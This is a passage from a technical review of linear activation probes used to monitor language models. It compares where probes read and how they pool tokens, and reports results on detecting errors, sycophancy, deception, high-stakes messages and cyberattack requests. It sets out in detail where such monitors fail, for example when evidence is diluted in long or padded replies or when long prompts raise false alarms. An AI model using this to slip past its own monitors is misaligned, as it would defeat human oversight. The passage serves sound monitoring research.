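Next, for a probe at layer *k*, they zeroed the attention from later tokens to the question's key words in every layer up to *k*. They called a reply question-anchored if this flipped the probe's verdict, and answer-anchored otherwise. Doing the same to randomly chosen question words had little effect, so the key words mattered. But sorting replies by whether the verdict flips guarantees that one group will look more sensitive than the other, so the case for two mechanisms depends on two further experiments.

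In one experiment, Luo and colleagues took correct replies and replaced the key words of the question with those of another question, so that the answer no longer fitted. The probe's prediction changed significantly more often on question-anchored replies than on answer-anchored ones. In the other, they deleted the question and ran the model on the reply alone. The probe's predictions shifted substantially on question-anchored replies but hardly changed on answer-anchored ones.

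Question-anchored replies were also more often correct than the other replies and tended to concern better-known subjects. Luo and colleagues conclude that the signal depends on information passing from the question to the answer when the model has stored the relevant fact, and that the probe otherwise relies on patterns in the reply itself.

A probe that gives the same verdict on "Sydney" whatever the question was can't be checking the answer against the question, which is a problem if the probe is meant to measure truth. It may instead be picking up features that tend to accompany wrong answers, such as vague phrasing or an unusual name. The N400 raised a similar problem when it tracked how well a word fitted rather than whether the sentence was true. For some replies, though, the verdict may stay the same because the reply repeats the question. Deleting the question before "The capital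 of Australia is Sydney" removes little information.

The experiments show more about where the signal comes from than about why it is strongest at the answer. Luo and colleagues saw the same two groups when they read the token before the answer or the final token of the reply. The answer span might still be best because, given the model's architecture, its last token is the first that can draw on both the question and the complete answer. Later tokens can too, but their activations may keep less information about whether the answer was right.

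The distinction can improve error detection. A second probe could tell from the activations which group a reply belonged to, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.93 for three of the larger models. Luo and colleagues used this probe to blend two specialised error probes, which raised the score for Llama-3-8b on TriviaQA from 0.78 to 0.81. Adjusting the attention between question and answer raised it to 0.83, but this changes the model's internal computation for detection, so a monitor can't simply reuse the activations from when the model wrote its reply.

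### Reading before the answer

Reading the last prompt token avoids the extraction problem and gives a result before the model writes anything. The scores can also look excellent. When Sadeghi and Becker tested this position with 4,000 PopQA questions, their probes reached AUROCs of 0.915 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.945 on Qwen3.5-9B and 0.933 on Gemma-3-12B-it. These are well above the 0.85 that Orgad and colleagues got at the answer with Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA.

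The two sets of numbers measure different things. For each question, Sadeghi and Becker collected one greedy answer and five random samples, and the probe had to predict whether any of the six was correct. They say this measures whether a correct answer is reachable, not whether the model recognises its own answer as false. When none of the six was correct, the model's greedy answer was usually an admission that it didn't know (82% of such questions for Llama, 92% for Qwen and 68% for Gemma). The probe could therefore score well largely by predicting when the model would decline to answer. Orgad and colleagues removed refusals, so their task was harder.

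Sadeghi and Becker also tested their probe on wrong answers alone. They compared uncertain errors, which the model repeated in at most two of the five samples, with confident errors, which it repeated in at least four. The probe flagged confident errors less often, although these are the ones a user has least chance of noticing. In all three models, it separated the two groups no better than the entropy of the first answer token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens.

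Even a perfect measure of difficulty says nothing about which of two answers to the same question is right. Imagine that half of all questions are easy, so that the model gets them right 90% of the time, and half are hard, so that it gets them right 10% of the time. A probe at the last prompt token recognises the hard questions perfectly and gives them a higher score. Now draw one wrong and one correct reply at random:

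- The wrong reply comes from a hard question and the correct one from an easy question with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The probe orders this pair correctly.
- Both replies come from questions of the same difficulty with probability 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. The probe gives them equal scores, which counts as half, or 0.09.
- In the remaining 0.01, the probe gets the order wrong.

The probe's AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90 overall, but exactly 0.5 among replies to any single question, because the probe reads the same activation for all of them.

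A probe at the answer doesn't have this limit. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 replies per question and chose the one that their answer-span probe scored as most likely to be correct. This beat the greedy answer, a random pick and a majority vote on all three tasks. The largest gains, up to 30 or 40 percentage points, came on questions where the model's replies didn't consistently favor the right answer.

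In principle, greedy decoding weakens this objection to reading the prompt, because the prompt then fully determines the reply. The last prompt token could therefore contain enough information to tell whether that reply will be right. Orgad and colleagues used greedy decoding, and probes still did better on the answer than on the end of the question in 39 of 40 combinations. Evidently, the models either don't determine everything about the reply before they start writing or don't store it where a linear probe can find it.

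A probe can also pick up difficulty from crude cues such as prompt length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses activations at the last prompt token to predict whether the model's first attempt at each of 444 programming tasks will pass its tests. Prompt length alone predicts this better than chance, so the study fits a straight line on length to each of the 2,560 activation values and subtracts what the line predicts.

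*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) controls for difficulty more directly by comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question. Early in the model's reasoning, before it had committed to an answer, activations added little to a baseline that included the question's difficulty. They could still separate correct from incorrect attempts at the same question, because the attempts had already diverged in wording and so had different activations. Activations between the prompt and the answer may therefore carry information about the particular attempt, at least in models that reason at length.

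Reading the prompt is still useful for deciding what to do before answering, such as looking something up or declining. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on trivia questions to predict whether the coming answer would be right, and the probes also worked on other sets of factual questions. In models that sometimes replied "I don't know", the probe's score strongly correlated with that reply, which fits the view that the score measures confidence. A system could use the prompt to decide whether to answer and the answer span to check the result.

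### Moving a probe to a new task

The signal appeared in similar places across tasks, but the probes transferred poorly. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other nine. Most scores were above 0.5, but this doesn't establish a general signal of truth, because each score was the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. A probe that ranked answers backwards, with an AUROC of 0.3, therefore counted as 0.7. A monitor in use can't detect that its scores should be reversed.

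The transferred probes also rarely did better than the lowest logit among the answer tokens, which needs no training. They may have been detecting mostly the model's confidence, which is visible in its output, rather than a shared sense of truth. Transfer succeeded most clearly between tasks that require similar skills. TriviaQA, HotpotQA and the film questions formed one group, and Winobias, Winogrande and NLI formed another. Liu and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They trained their version of the Orgad probe on questions that require combining several facts, and without retrieved passages it scored between 0.75 and 0.86 on three sets of simpler factual questions.

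A designer who moves a monitor from trivia to arithmetic can therefore still start by reading the last token of the answer, but should expect to train a new probe on arithmetic errors.

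## Is it better to read the last token or to average the response?

A monitor that reads the answer span must first locate the answer. Two simpler designs skip that step. A last-token readout scores only the final token of the read window, and a mean-pooled readout averages over the whole window. Averaging tends to work better when the evidence is spread through the text, while the last token tends to work better when the evidence comes at or near the end.

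### The case for each

The argument for reading the last token is that only it can draw on the whole text. But the model may not have kept the relevant information at that position. In the Sydney reply, the next token after "a lovely place to visit." is probably an end-of-turn marker whichever city is the capital, so keeping track of the mistake would do little to help the model predict that token.

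The last token may also be just a punctuation mark. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) compared the two methods for computing vectors that represent a text's language. Averaging worked better, which the paper attributes to the last token's sensitivity to position and punctuation. But language is an easy case for averaging, because nearly every word in a text indicates its language.

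An average doesn't rely on any one token, and random differences between tokens partly cancel. It can also collect information that no single token holds in full. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) gave image captions to Qwen3-14B, asked it to imagine each scene, and recorded the activations at the 128 tokens it generated. They then checked whether captions of similar-looking images produced similar activations, using a separate image model to measure how similar the images were. Similarities computed from the average over the generated tokens matched the image model's better than those from any single token.

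Wang and colleagues argue that noise reduction alone can't explain the gain from averaging. When they added random noise to the averaged activations, the match with the image model got worse. But when they first shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, removing the noise didn't improve the match. This shows that averaging can't create a match out of unrelated material, but it leaves open how much of the gain comes from cancelling noise when the tokens do share relevant content.

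Their result is limited evidence for mean-pooled monitors. It concerns how similar 1,024 captions are to one another, not whether a classifier can flag a single bad reply. Averaging also helped only for tokens the model generated. Averaging over the prompt did no better than using the best tokens near its end, and it matched the image model much less well than averaging over generated tokens (0.184 against 0.410 on their measure). When Qwen3 processed text that a different model had written, the match improved at first and then declined as more tokens were averaged. Wang and colleagues suspect that the later text contradicted facts Qwen3 had learned; in one example, it placed a Dublin power station in Ontario. Many probe experiments use replies that the monitored model didn't write, so they may understate how well averaging works on a model's own text.

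### Averaging scores or averaging activations

Suppose the window has *n* tokens with activations *h*₁ to *h*ₙ. The average of a linear probe's scores is

(1/*n*) · Σ over *t* of (*w* · *h*ₜ + *b*) = *w* · ( (1/*n*) · Σ over *t* of *h*ₜ ) + *b*

The right-hand side is the score of the average activation, so scoring each token and averaging the results gives the same number as averaging the activations and scoring once. Bajwa and Poesio score each token first, which lets them colour a text by each token's contribution.

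Converting each score to a number between 0 and 1 before averaging gives a different result from averaging the scores first and then converting. For example, three tokens with scores of 4, −1 and −1 have an average of 0.67, which the usual conversion, the sigmoid function, turns into 0.66. Converting first gives 0.98, 0.27 and 0.27, which average 0.51. The conversion compresses extreme scores, so one very suspicious token counts for less when the monitor converts first.

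Training is different, even for a linear probe. A developer can average the activations of each training text and give the probe one example per text, or treat every token as a separate example with the label of its text. With the second method, "Good" and "question" are labeled false when they come from the Sydney reply and true when they come from the Canberra reply, although their activations are identical in both.

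A difference-of-means probe uses the gap between the two groups' average activations as its weights. Training it on separate tokens or on each text's average gives the same weights if all texts have the same length. If lengths vary, training on separate tokens gives long texts more influence. Logistic regression can give different weights even at equal lengths, because it also responds to how much the activations vary. The activation at a single token depends heavily on which word is there, and much of that variation cancels in an average, so a probe trained on averages can rely on patterns that would be too noisy from one token to the next. Two monitors called "mean-pooled" may therefore score new text by the same rule but with different weights.

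### How irrelevant tokens dilute an average

Averaging weakens the signal when only a few tokens carry evidence. A simple model of the scores shows by how much. Suppose every token in a harmless text has an average score of zero. In a text the monitor should flag, *k* of the *n* tokens score *d* higher on average, and the rest still have an average score of zero. Each score also has noise with standard deviation *s*, and the noise at any two tokens of the same text has correlation *r*. This correlation could be positive because the topic or style of a text may push all its scores up or down together.

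Averaging shrinks the difference between the two kinds of text from *d* to (*k*/*n*)*d*. It also shrinks the noise. The variance of a sum of *n* scores contains *n* terms of size *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of size *r s*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average, *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The separation, meaning the difference in units of noise, is therefore

separation = (*k*/*n*) · *d* / ( *s* · √( (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n* ) )

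If the noise follows a normal distribution, AUROC = Φ(separation/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

Now let *d* = 2*s* and *n* = 50. A monitor that reads one token carrying the shift has a separation of 2 and an AUROC of 0.92. The average does as follows:

| Tokens carrying the shift | Noise correlation *r* | Separation of the average | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
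| 2 of 50 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| 2 of 50 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| 10 of 50 | 0 | 2.8 | 0.98 |
| 10 of 50 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 50 of 50 | 0 | 14.1 | 1.00 |
| 50 of 50 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.98 |

Averaging loses most of a strong signal when only two tokens are informative, but when 50 are, it works better than reading any single token, even if the noise is heavily correlated.

The break-even point depends strongly on how correlated the noise is between tokens. Averaging beats reading one informative token when *k*/*n* is greater than √((1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*). In a 50-token text, averaging needs at least 8 informative tokens if the noise is independent, but at least 36 if *r* is 0.5. Averaging doesn't cancel the noise that tokens share, so the noise in the average never falls below *s*√*r*, however long the text is.

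The comparison so far favors the single token because it assumes that the monitor reads one that carries the shift. If the last token carries none of it, reading that token scores 0.5. But with two informative tokens in 50 and independent noise, a last token that kept only 30% of the shift would still beat the average.

Padding also makes an average less accurate. Adding another 50 irrelevant tokens to a reply with two informative ones lowers the average's AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61 when the noise is independent. Wordy models are therefore harder to monitor by averaging. Real tokens differ in how much evidence and noise they carry, which this calculation ignores, but *k*, *n* and *r* are still the quantities to consider.

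### Texts of different lengths

The model treats all texts as equally long. When lengths vary, averaging can go wrong even if the irrelevant tokens add no noise. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana found this problem when they trained probes to judge claims (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026). They appended "Is this claim true? Yes" to each claim, made a second version ending in "No", and subtracted the activations of one from those of the other. The two versions differ only in the final token, so all earlier activations cancel. For a text of *L* tokens, the averaged difference is the last-token difference divided by *L*.

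Averaging divides a difference at the last token by the number of tokens in the prompt. This would not change the ranking of examples if every prompt had the same length, but the typical prompt had 17 to 20 tokens in one dataset and about 195 in another, so averaging made the same difference about ten times smaller in the second. Gorbett and colleagues compared the two readouts on 15 models and five datasets. Reading the last token instead of the average raised the AUROC of difference-of-means probes by 0.022 and did not change it for logistic probes. The gain was largest on a dataset of long claims and absent on one of short claims.

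The other measure was how often the probes of two different models both classified the same false claim as true. This rate fell from 11.0% to 9.1% with difference-of-means probes and from 12.2% to 8.8% with logistic ones. Unlike AUROC, it depends on a threshold, so a change of scale can affect it by moving examples across the threshold, even if their order stays the same.

Chat-template tokens create a similar problem. They made up 53% of the tokens in Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes training examples. If they carried no evidence, including them would shrink the average difference between the classes to 47% of its size. Template tokens that come before the user's words have the same activations in every example, so they add no noise and wouldn't change the ranking of messages of equal length, but they can change it when lengths differ. Suppose the template has 30 tokens that each score 0.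 With the template included, a 30-token message with an average score of 2 drops to 1, while a 120-token message with an average of 1.5 drops only to 1.2 and so ranks higher.

Template tokens after the user's message can draw on it, so excluding them may discard useful readings, though it avoids diluting the average. Excluding them also changes which token is last.

### High-stakes messages, flattery and deception

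Bajwa and Poesio made an unusually direct comparison by varying the pooling while keeping the model (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), the training texts and the layer fixed for each behaviour. They fitted each readout by difference of means and by logistic regression, and tested it on held-out examples of the training data and on less familiar data.

These are the AUROCs:

| Test set | Difference of means, last | Difference of means, average | Logistic, last | Logistic, average |
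|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, held out | 0.885 | 0.962 | 0.968 | 0.993 |
| High stakes, real conversations | 0.687 | 0.737 | 0.686 | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy, held out | 0.976 | 0.928 | 0.975 | 0.970 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | 0.879 | 0.802 | 0.847 | 0.825 |
| Deception, held out | 0.948 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Deception, same answer in two contexts | 0.959 | 0.992 | 0.818 | 0.974 |
| Deception, role-play | 0.669 | 0.654 | 0.554 | 0.706 |

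For high-stakes text, averaging did better than reading the last token in all four comparisons. The training examples are pairs of single messages, such as a request to assess the risk of a dam failing because lives are at stake and a request to help design a park. A typical message has 58 tokens in the window, and many of them suggest how serious the situation is. The unfamiliar test set contains 2,984 real conversations with several turns, where a worrying remark can come early and a harmless one last.

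McKenzie and colleagues, who built the high-stakes training set, also found that a last-token probe performed poorly on this task. They left template tokens in the window, while Bajwa and Poesio removed them, so the poor performance doesn't seem to depend on whether the last token is a template marker or part of the user's text.

Averaging had a higher AUROC on the real conversations, but this didn't make it more useful at a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, the averaged logistic probe caught 86% of the held-out high-stakes messages and the last-token version caught 68%. On the real conversations, the averaged probe caught 5.1% and the last-token probe 5.5%, so neither would have been much use as a monitor.

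The result was the opposite for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim. In each example, a user who claims to be a professor states a belief and asks the assistant for its view. One user thinks Bishkek is in Germany. The sycophantic reply is "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany." and the candid reply is the same sentence with "Kyrgyzstan" in place of "Germany". The sycophantic reply has 12 tokens in the window. Only the last two, "Germany" and the full stop, come late enough to reflect which answer the reply gives, so the other ten dilute the average.

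Last-token probes scored higher than averaged probes in all four comparisons here too, although the margin was only 0.005 for logistic regression on held-out replies. On arithmetic, where users claim things like 18 − 12 = 5, the best last-token probe scored 0.879 and the best averaged probe scored 0.825. At a 1% false positive rate, the last-token difference-of-means probe caught 20% of the sycophantic arithmetic replies, while the averaged version caught 1.8%.

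These scores may partly reflect how well the probes detect any agreement, rather than agreement with something false. In 29% of the candid training replies, the user is right and the assistant agrees, which should make a probe less likely to learn agreement alone. But Bajwa and Poesio didn't test how well the probes separate these replies from sycophantic ones. The comparison of positions still holds, because the same word determines both whether the assistant agrees and whether the reply is false.

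Bajwa and Poesio picked each layer by how well a mean-pooled probe did on the training data, which may have given averaging a slight advantage. That makes the last token's better result on sycophancy more convincing and averaging's better result on high-stakes text a little less so.

The deception results are mixed. Averaging did better on the test set where identical answers appear in an honest and a deceptive context, so any token of the answer could carry the signal. That set has only 54 examples, and for difference-of-means probes the 95% intervals overlap (0.90 to 0.99 for the last token, 0.97 to 1.00 for the average). On role-play, where the honest and deceptive replies are worded differently, averaging helped logistic regression much more clearly, while for difference of means the last token scored 0.015 higher, well within the uncertainty.

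The last-token deception probes were also at a disadvantage because they were trained and tested on different kinds of tokens. They trained on mid-sentence tokens from the truncated statements described earlier, like "as" in "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", but were tested on the end of a finished reply. Logistic regression may have relied on details of the mid-sentence activations that don't hold at full stops. This change affects an averaged probe less because it trains on several tokens per fragment and is tested on a whole reply. The poor score of 0.554 on role-play is therefore weak evidence against the last token in general.

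### Truthfulness and sentiment

Sadeghi and Becker compared the readouts on two properties whose evidence appears in different parts of the text. For truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA questions, which are designed to invite common misconceptions, and followed each with a true or false answer from the dataset. For sentiment, they used positive and negative Yelp reviews, cut off after 120 words. The averaging probe used activations from only the answer for truthfulness, but from the whole text for sentiment.

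The table shows the last-token probe's AUROC and how much higher or lower each alternative scored. Max pooling takes the highest token score in the window.

| Property | Model | Last token | Change with averaging | Change with max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.957 | −0.016 | −0.051 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | −0.007 | −0.092 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 0.969 | −0.013 | −0.101 |
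| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.983 | +0.006 | −0.043 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.968 | +0.015 | −0.078 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 0.982 | +0.009 | −0.054 |

Reading the last token worked better than averaging for truthfulness in all three models, although the difference for Qwen was not statistically significant. Averaging worked better for sentiment in all three, but none of those differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging does no harm there because a review expresses its sentiment throughout.

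The differences between the last token and the average are small, at most 0.016. One likely reason is that the truthfulness window contains only the answer, and TruthfulQA answers are short, so few irrelevant tokens dilute the average. Averaging would probably have done worse if the window had included the question or the answers had been as chatty as the Sydney reply.

Max pooling did worse than reading the last token in all six cases, but this was the mismatched variant described earlier, which applies weights learned at last tokens to every token. Sadeghi and Becker interpret the results as a sign that those weights don't carry over to other positions, not as evidence against max pooling itself. They also tried max pooling with weights estimated from averaged activations, which never beat the last token either. They didn't train a probe on all the individual token positions.

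In *Caught in the Act*, which used longer texts, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found that probes performed worse when they combined tokens than when they read only the final position. They had models write persuasive arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then trained logistic probes to tell the two apart. The best final-position probes were more than 90% accurate. The comparison is harder to interpret because the paper gives no figures for it and doesn't name the pooling rule. The drop could come from averaging, from taking the maximum or from a mismatch with training.

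Averaging may do poorly on a persuasive argument for a wrong answer because most of the argument's sentences can be true, even if it defends that answer from start to finish. The argument is wrong because of how those sentences relate to the question, and a token at the end is better placed to reflect that than most earlier tokens. This explanation is untested.

### When the last token answers a question

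Researchers use "last token" to refer to very different positions. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) classified sentences from company reports and news by whether they concerned environmental, social or governance matters. They placed each sentence inside a prompt that typically defined the concept and ended with a cue such as "Answer:", and then added a chat template. Their last token is the end of that whole prompt, not of the sentence.

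This makes it a better place to read. The model needs a judgement about the text to predict the token after "Answer:", but that judgement is of little use for prediction at the end of an ordinary reply. Gorbett and colleagues' last token is partly similar, since it is a "Yes" or "No" that follows a question about the claim. The success of either design is therefore little evidence of how well a monitor would work if it read the full stop at the end of a normal response. A monitor could append such a question to each finished reply, but the model would then have to process extra tokens, and the monitor would no longer rely only on activations that already exist.

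Even with this help, the last token wasn't always the best choice. Hazenoot and colleagues tried the last token, the average and the maximum on four models with 2,000 sentences per topic. The best probe for environmental sentences used the last token, while the best ones for social and governance sentences used the maximum. Last-token accuracy also depended on the prompt, varying by 3 to 5 percentage points on governance across seven wordings. With the maximum, which they report for one model, it varied by 1.4 points.

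Averaging worked better for measuring how much of a text concerned a topic. Hazenoot and colleagues built paragraphs of ten sentences, of which *k* were about the topic, and checked whether a probe's score rose with *k*. The rank correlation was between 0.82 and 0.93 for the averaged probe, compared with 0.61 to 0.89 for whichever pooling method had been best at classifying single sentences. The average rises in proportion to the share of sentences about the topic, which is what they wanted to measure. This is a disadvantage for a monitor looking for one lie in a long, mostly honest reply, because the honest sentences dilute the signal.

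### What predicts the winner

The table lists the studies by what their last token was:

| Study and property | What stands at the last token | Better readout |
|---|---|---|
| Bajwa and Poesio, high stakes | End of the last message | Average |
| Bajwa and Poesio, sycophancy | Full stop right after the answer | Last token |
| Bajwa and Poesio, deception | Mid-sentence word in training, end of reply in testing | Mixed, more often the average |
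| Sadeghi and Becker, truthfulness | End of a short answer | Last token, by a little |
| Sadeghi and Becker, sentiment | End of a review, or wherever the 120-word limit fell | No clear difference |
| Boxo and colleagues, deceptive arguments | End of a generated argument | Last token, size unknown |
| Gorbett and colleagues, truth of claims | An appended "Yes" or "No" | Last token |
| Hazenoot and colleagues, topic of a sentence | End of a prompt about the topic | Last token or maximum, depending on the topic |

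Most of these results can be explained by the share of tokens in the window that carry evidence and whether the last token comes soon after that evidence. Averaging works better when the share is large, as with stakes, and the last token works better when the share is small and the evidence comes at the end, as in the sycophantic replies. The better method can therefore differ even for the same property. Averaging would probably suit sycophancy in a long, flattering letter, though it does not suit Bajwa and Poesio's one-line replies. They similarly conclude that the best pooling depends on the data.

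A designer can estimate the share of relevant tokens before training a monitor by lining up pairs of positive and negative examples and seeing where they start to differ. Narrowing the window can raise that share by leaving out irrelevant tokens. If the window contains only the name "Sydney" and the name is a single token, reading the last token and averaging give the same result.

Both readouts work poorly when the evidence is brief and comes early. Suppose the model names Sydney as Australia's capital and then adds travel tips until the reply reaches 300 tokens. With two informative tokens and independent noise, the average would have an AUROC of only 0.56. The last token would help only if its activation still carried some trace of the mistake after the travel tips.

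## Can a monitor learn which tokens to read?

A monitor that could find "Sydney" in a 300-token reply on its own would not dilute the evidence by averaging over every token, or miss the mistake because the last token keeps no trace of it. Several pooling rules are designed to do this. Some favour the tokens that score highest, while others train a second set of weights to set how much each token counts. These rules can detect brief evidence that an average would lose, but some of them also raise far more false alarms on long texts.

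### Rules that favour some tokens over others

Let *s*(*t*) be a linear probe's score at token *t*, and suppose the tokens "capital", "is", "Sydney", the comma and "a" score 0, 1, 4, 1 and 0. Different rules turn these into very different results:

| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | *s*(*n*) | 0 |
| Average | (1/*n*) · Σ *s*(*t*) | 1.2 |
| Max pooling | max over *t* of *s*(*t*) | 4 |
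| Softmax weighting (*φ* = 1) | Σ *a*(*t*) · *s*(*t*), where *a*(*t*) = exp(*s*(*t*)/*φ*) / Σ exp(*s*(*j*)/*φ*) | 3.6 |
| Rolling-window maximum (3 tokens) | highest average of any 3 neighbouring scores | 2 |
| Exponential moving average (*α* = 0.5) | max over *t* of *m*(*t*), where *m*(*t*) = *α* · *s*(*t*) + (1 − *α*) · *m*(*t* − 1) and *m*(0) = 0 | 2.25 |

The softmax function turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. A very low temperature *φ* puts all the weight on the highest score, which is max pooling, and a very high one gives every token the same weight, which is averaging. At *φ* = 5, the result in the example drops from 3.6 to 1.7. The exponential moving average with *α* = 0.5 halves each token's influence every time a new token arrives, so it reacts to short runs of high scores with a small delay.

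In all these rules, one set of probe weights does all the work. An attention probe trains two. A query vector *q* sets how much each token counts, and a value vector *v* sets what it contributes:

*a*(*t*) = exp(*q* · *h*(*t*)) / Σ exp(*q* · *h*(*j*))

score = Σ *a*(*t*) · (*v* · *h*(*t*))

Softmax weighting is the special case where *q* equals *v*/*φ*, so that only a high-scoring token can get a high weight. With a separate query, the probe can also give high weight to a token that suggests the text is harmless. Many designs use several pairs of queries and values, called heads, and sum their results.

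Kramár and colleagues replace the weighted average in each head with a maximum. They first pass each activation through a small neural network, which gives *y*(*t*), and then compute

MultiMax score = Σ over heads *k* of ( max over *t* of *v*ₖ · *y*(*t*) )

Each head picks its own token, so in principle one head could respond to the name of a piece of software and another to a request to break into it, even if the two are far apart in the text.

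An attention probe can imitate simpler rules. If *q* is zero, every token gets the same weight, which is the same as averaging. A version by the research group EleutherAI adds a learned preference for early or late positions, so it can also put all its weight on the last token. This version should therefore never do worse than either rule, but training doesn't always find the best setting. On one collection of datasets, EleutherAI's single-head probes had mixed results against averaging, while its eight-head probes mostly beat averaging. On another collection, the eight-head probes were not clearly better than reading the last token.

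### Six rules on high-stakes messages

McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules: the last token, the average, the maximum, softmax weighting, a rolling-window maximum over 40 tokens, and attention with one head. They trained each probe on Llama-3.3-70B's activations for messages that GPT-4o had written to be high- or low-stakes. They evaluated the probes on datasets from other sources, including real chats, medical notes and requests to use software tools.

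Attention did best on the development datasets, with a mean AUROC above 0.95, but it was only slightly better than softmax weighting and averaging. On the test datasets, softmax weighting scored slightly higher than attention. The last-token probe consistently did poorly. McKenzie and colleagues think this is because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its tokens, and only attention, softmax weighting and averaging take all of them into account. The two rules based on maxima did nearly as well as the best methods on a set of medical dialogues, perhaps because single words indicate the stakes there.

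Learning the weights also takes more data. With few training examples, averaging was the strongest of the three leading rules.

At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language model used as a monitor caught 55%. Learning which tokens to read did not make the probe reliable enough to use on its own.

Bajwa and Poesio trained attention probes on the same kind of messages with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On held-out messages, attention scored slightly higher than averaging with logistic regression (0.996 against 0.993). On real conversations, averaging did better (0.774 against 0.755). The learned weights may have fitted features of the synthetic messages that real conversations lack. On held-out sycophantic replies, where dilution hurt averaging, attention scored within 0.002 of the best last-token probe.

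Attention was therefore close to the better of the two simple rules on both behaviours, although the better rule differed between them. EleutherAI reached a similar conclusion on its own datasets. This makes attention a reasonable choice for a designer who doesn't know how the evidence is spread across tokens, even if it rarely performs much better than the alternatives.

### What a maximum costs

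Max pooling raises an alarm if any token crosses the threshold, so every harmless token is another chance for a false alarm. If each token has a chance *p* of crossing and the tokens are independent, the chance that none of *n* tokens crosses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The false positive rate for the whole text is therefore

false positive rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.001, a 10-token reply triggers a false alarm 1% of the time and a 1,000-token reply 63% of the time.

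To hold the rate for the whole text at a chosen level *A*, we solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − (1 − *A*)^(1/*n*) ≈ *A*/*n* when *A* is small

The permitted rate per token falls in proportion as the text gets longer, so the threshold has to rise. The table shows how much it rises if harmless scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The last column shows how often the monitor would catch a text in which one token scores, on average, 4 higher than a harmless token and the rest look harmless.

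| Tokens | False alarms with the threshold fixed at 3.09 | Threshold for 1% false alarms | Share of single-token spikes caught at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 3.09 | 82% |
| 100 | 10% | 3.72 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.26 | 40% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 4.75 | 23% |

The threshold rises slowly, but each increase makes the monitor miss more. A maximum is still much better than an average at finding a single token. In the 1,000-token text, an average with a 1% false positive rate would catch the spike only 1.4% of the time.

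An average needs the opposite adjustment because its noise shrinks as the text gets longer. The threshold that gives 1% false alarms falls from 0.74 at 10 tokens to 0.07 at 1,000. With either rule, a threshold that suits short replies will be wrong for long ones.

Real scores at neighbouring tokens tend to rise and fall together, so 1,000 tokens give fewer than 1,000 separate chances of a false alarm. If all tokens had the same score, the false-alarm rate would stay at 0.1% however long the text was. Extreme values may also be more common in real scores than in a normal distribution. A designer should therefore measure false alarms on harmless texts of each length and set the thresholds from those measurements, using the formula only as a guide.

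A further difficulty for a monitor that runs while the model writes is that the reply's final length is unknown. The highest score so far can only rise, so a long enough conversation will eventually cross any threshold that harmless tokens sometimes reach. One option is to raise the threshold as the text grows. Another is to limit false alarms per million tokens instead of per conversation, which allows a fixed threshold but flags people with long conversations more often.

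Averaging scores over short windows before taking the maximum reduces the noise, but the window should be about as long as the evidence. Suppose ten neighbouring tokens in the 1,000-token text each score 2 higher than normal. Max pooling with a threshold of 4.26 detects them only about 11% of the time. Averaging over ten tokens shrinks the noise by a factor of √10 and leaves the shift the same, so the shift grows from 2 to 6.3 units of noise and the monitor detects it about 98% of the time. But if only one token scores higher, by 4, averaging over the same window reduces the shift to 1.3 units and the monitor nearly always misses it.

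The right threshold also depends on how well the scores are calibrated. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's forecasts of world events would be correct. Attention probes ranked the forecasts well but were persistently overconfident, so a score of 0.9 didn't mean a 90% chance of being correct. Probes that used how activations vary together across tokens ranked the forecasts about as well and were much better calibrated. AUROC doesn't measure this difference because it depends only on the order of the scores.

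### Prompts of nearly a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues ran into a practical problem with long prompts when they built probes to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and set the thresholds on other short prompts. They then tested the probes on prompts that were mostly code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attack versions, a harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code.

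| Probe | False alarms on harmless long prompts | Missed attacks in long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of linear scores | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Exponential moving average | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.17% | 1.34% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 43.97% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax in training and use | 7.76% | 0.4% |
| The same with 20 heads | 82.14% | 0.0% |
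| Attention within rolling windows | 1.23% | 3.03% |

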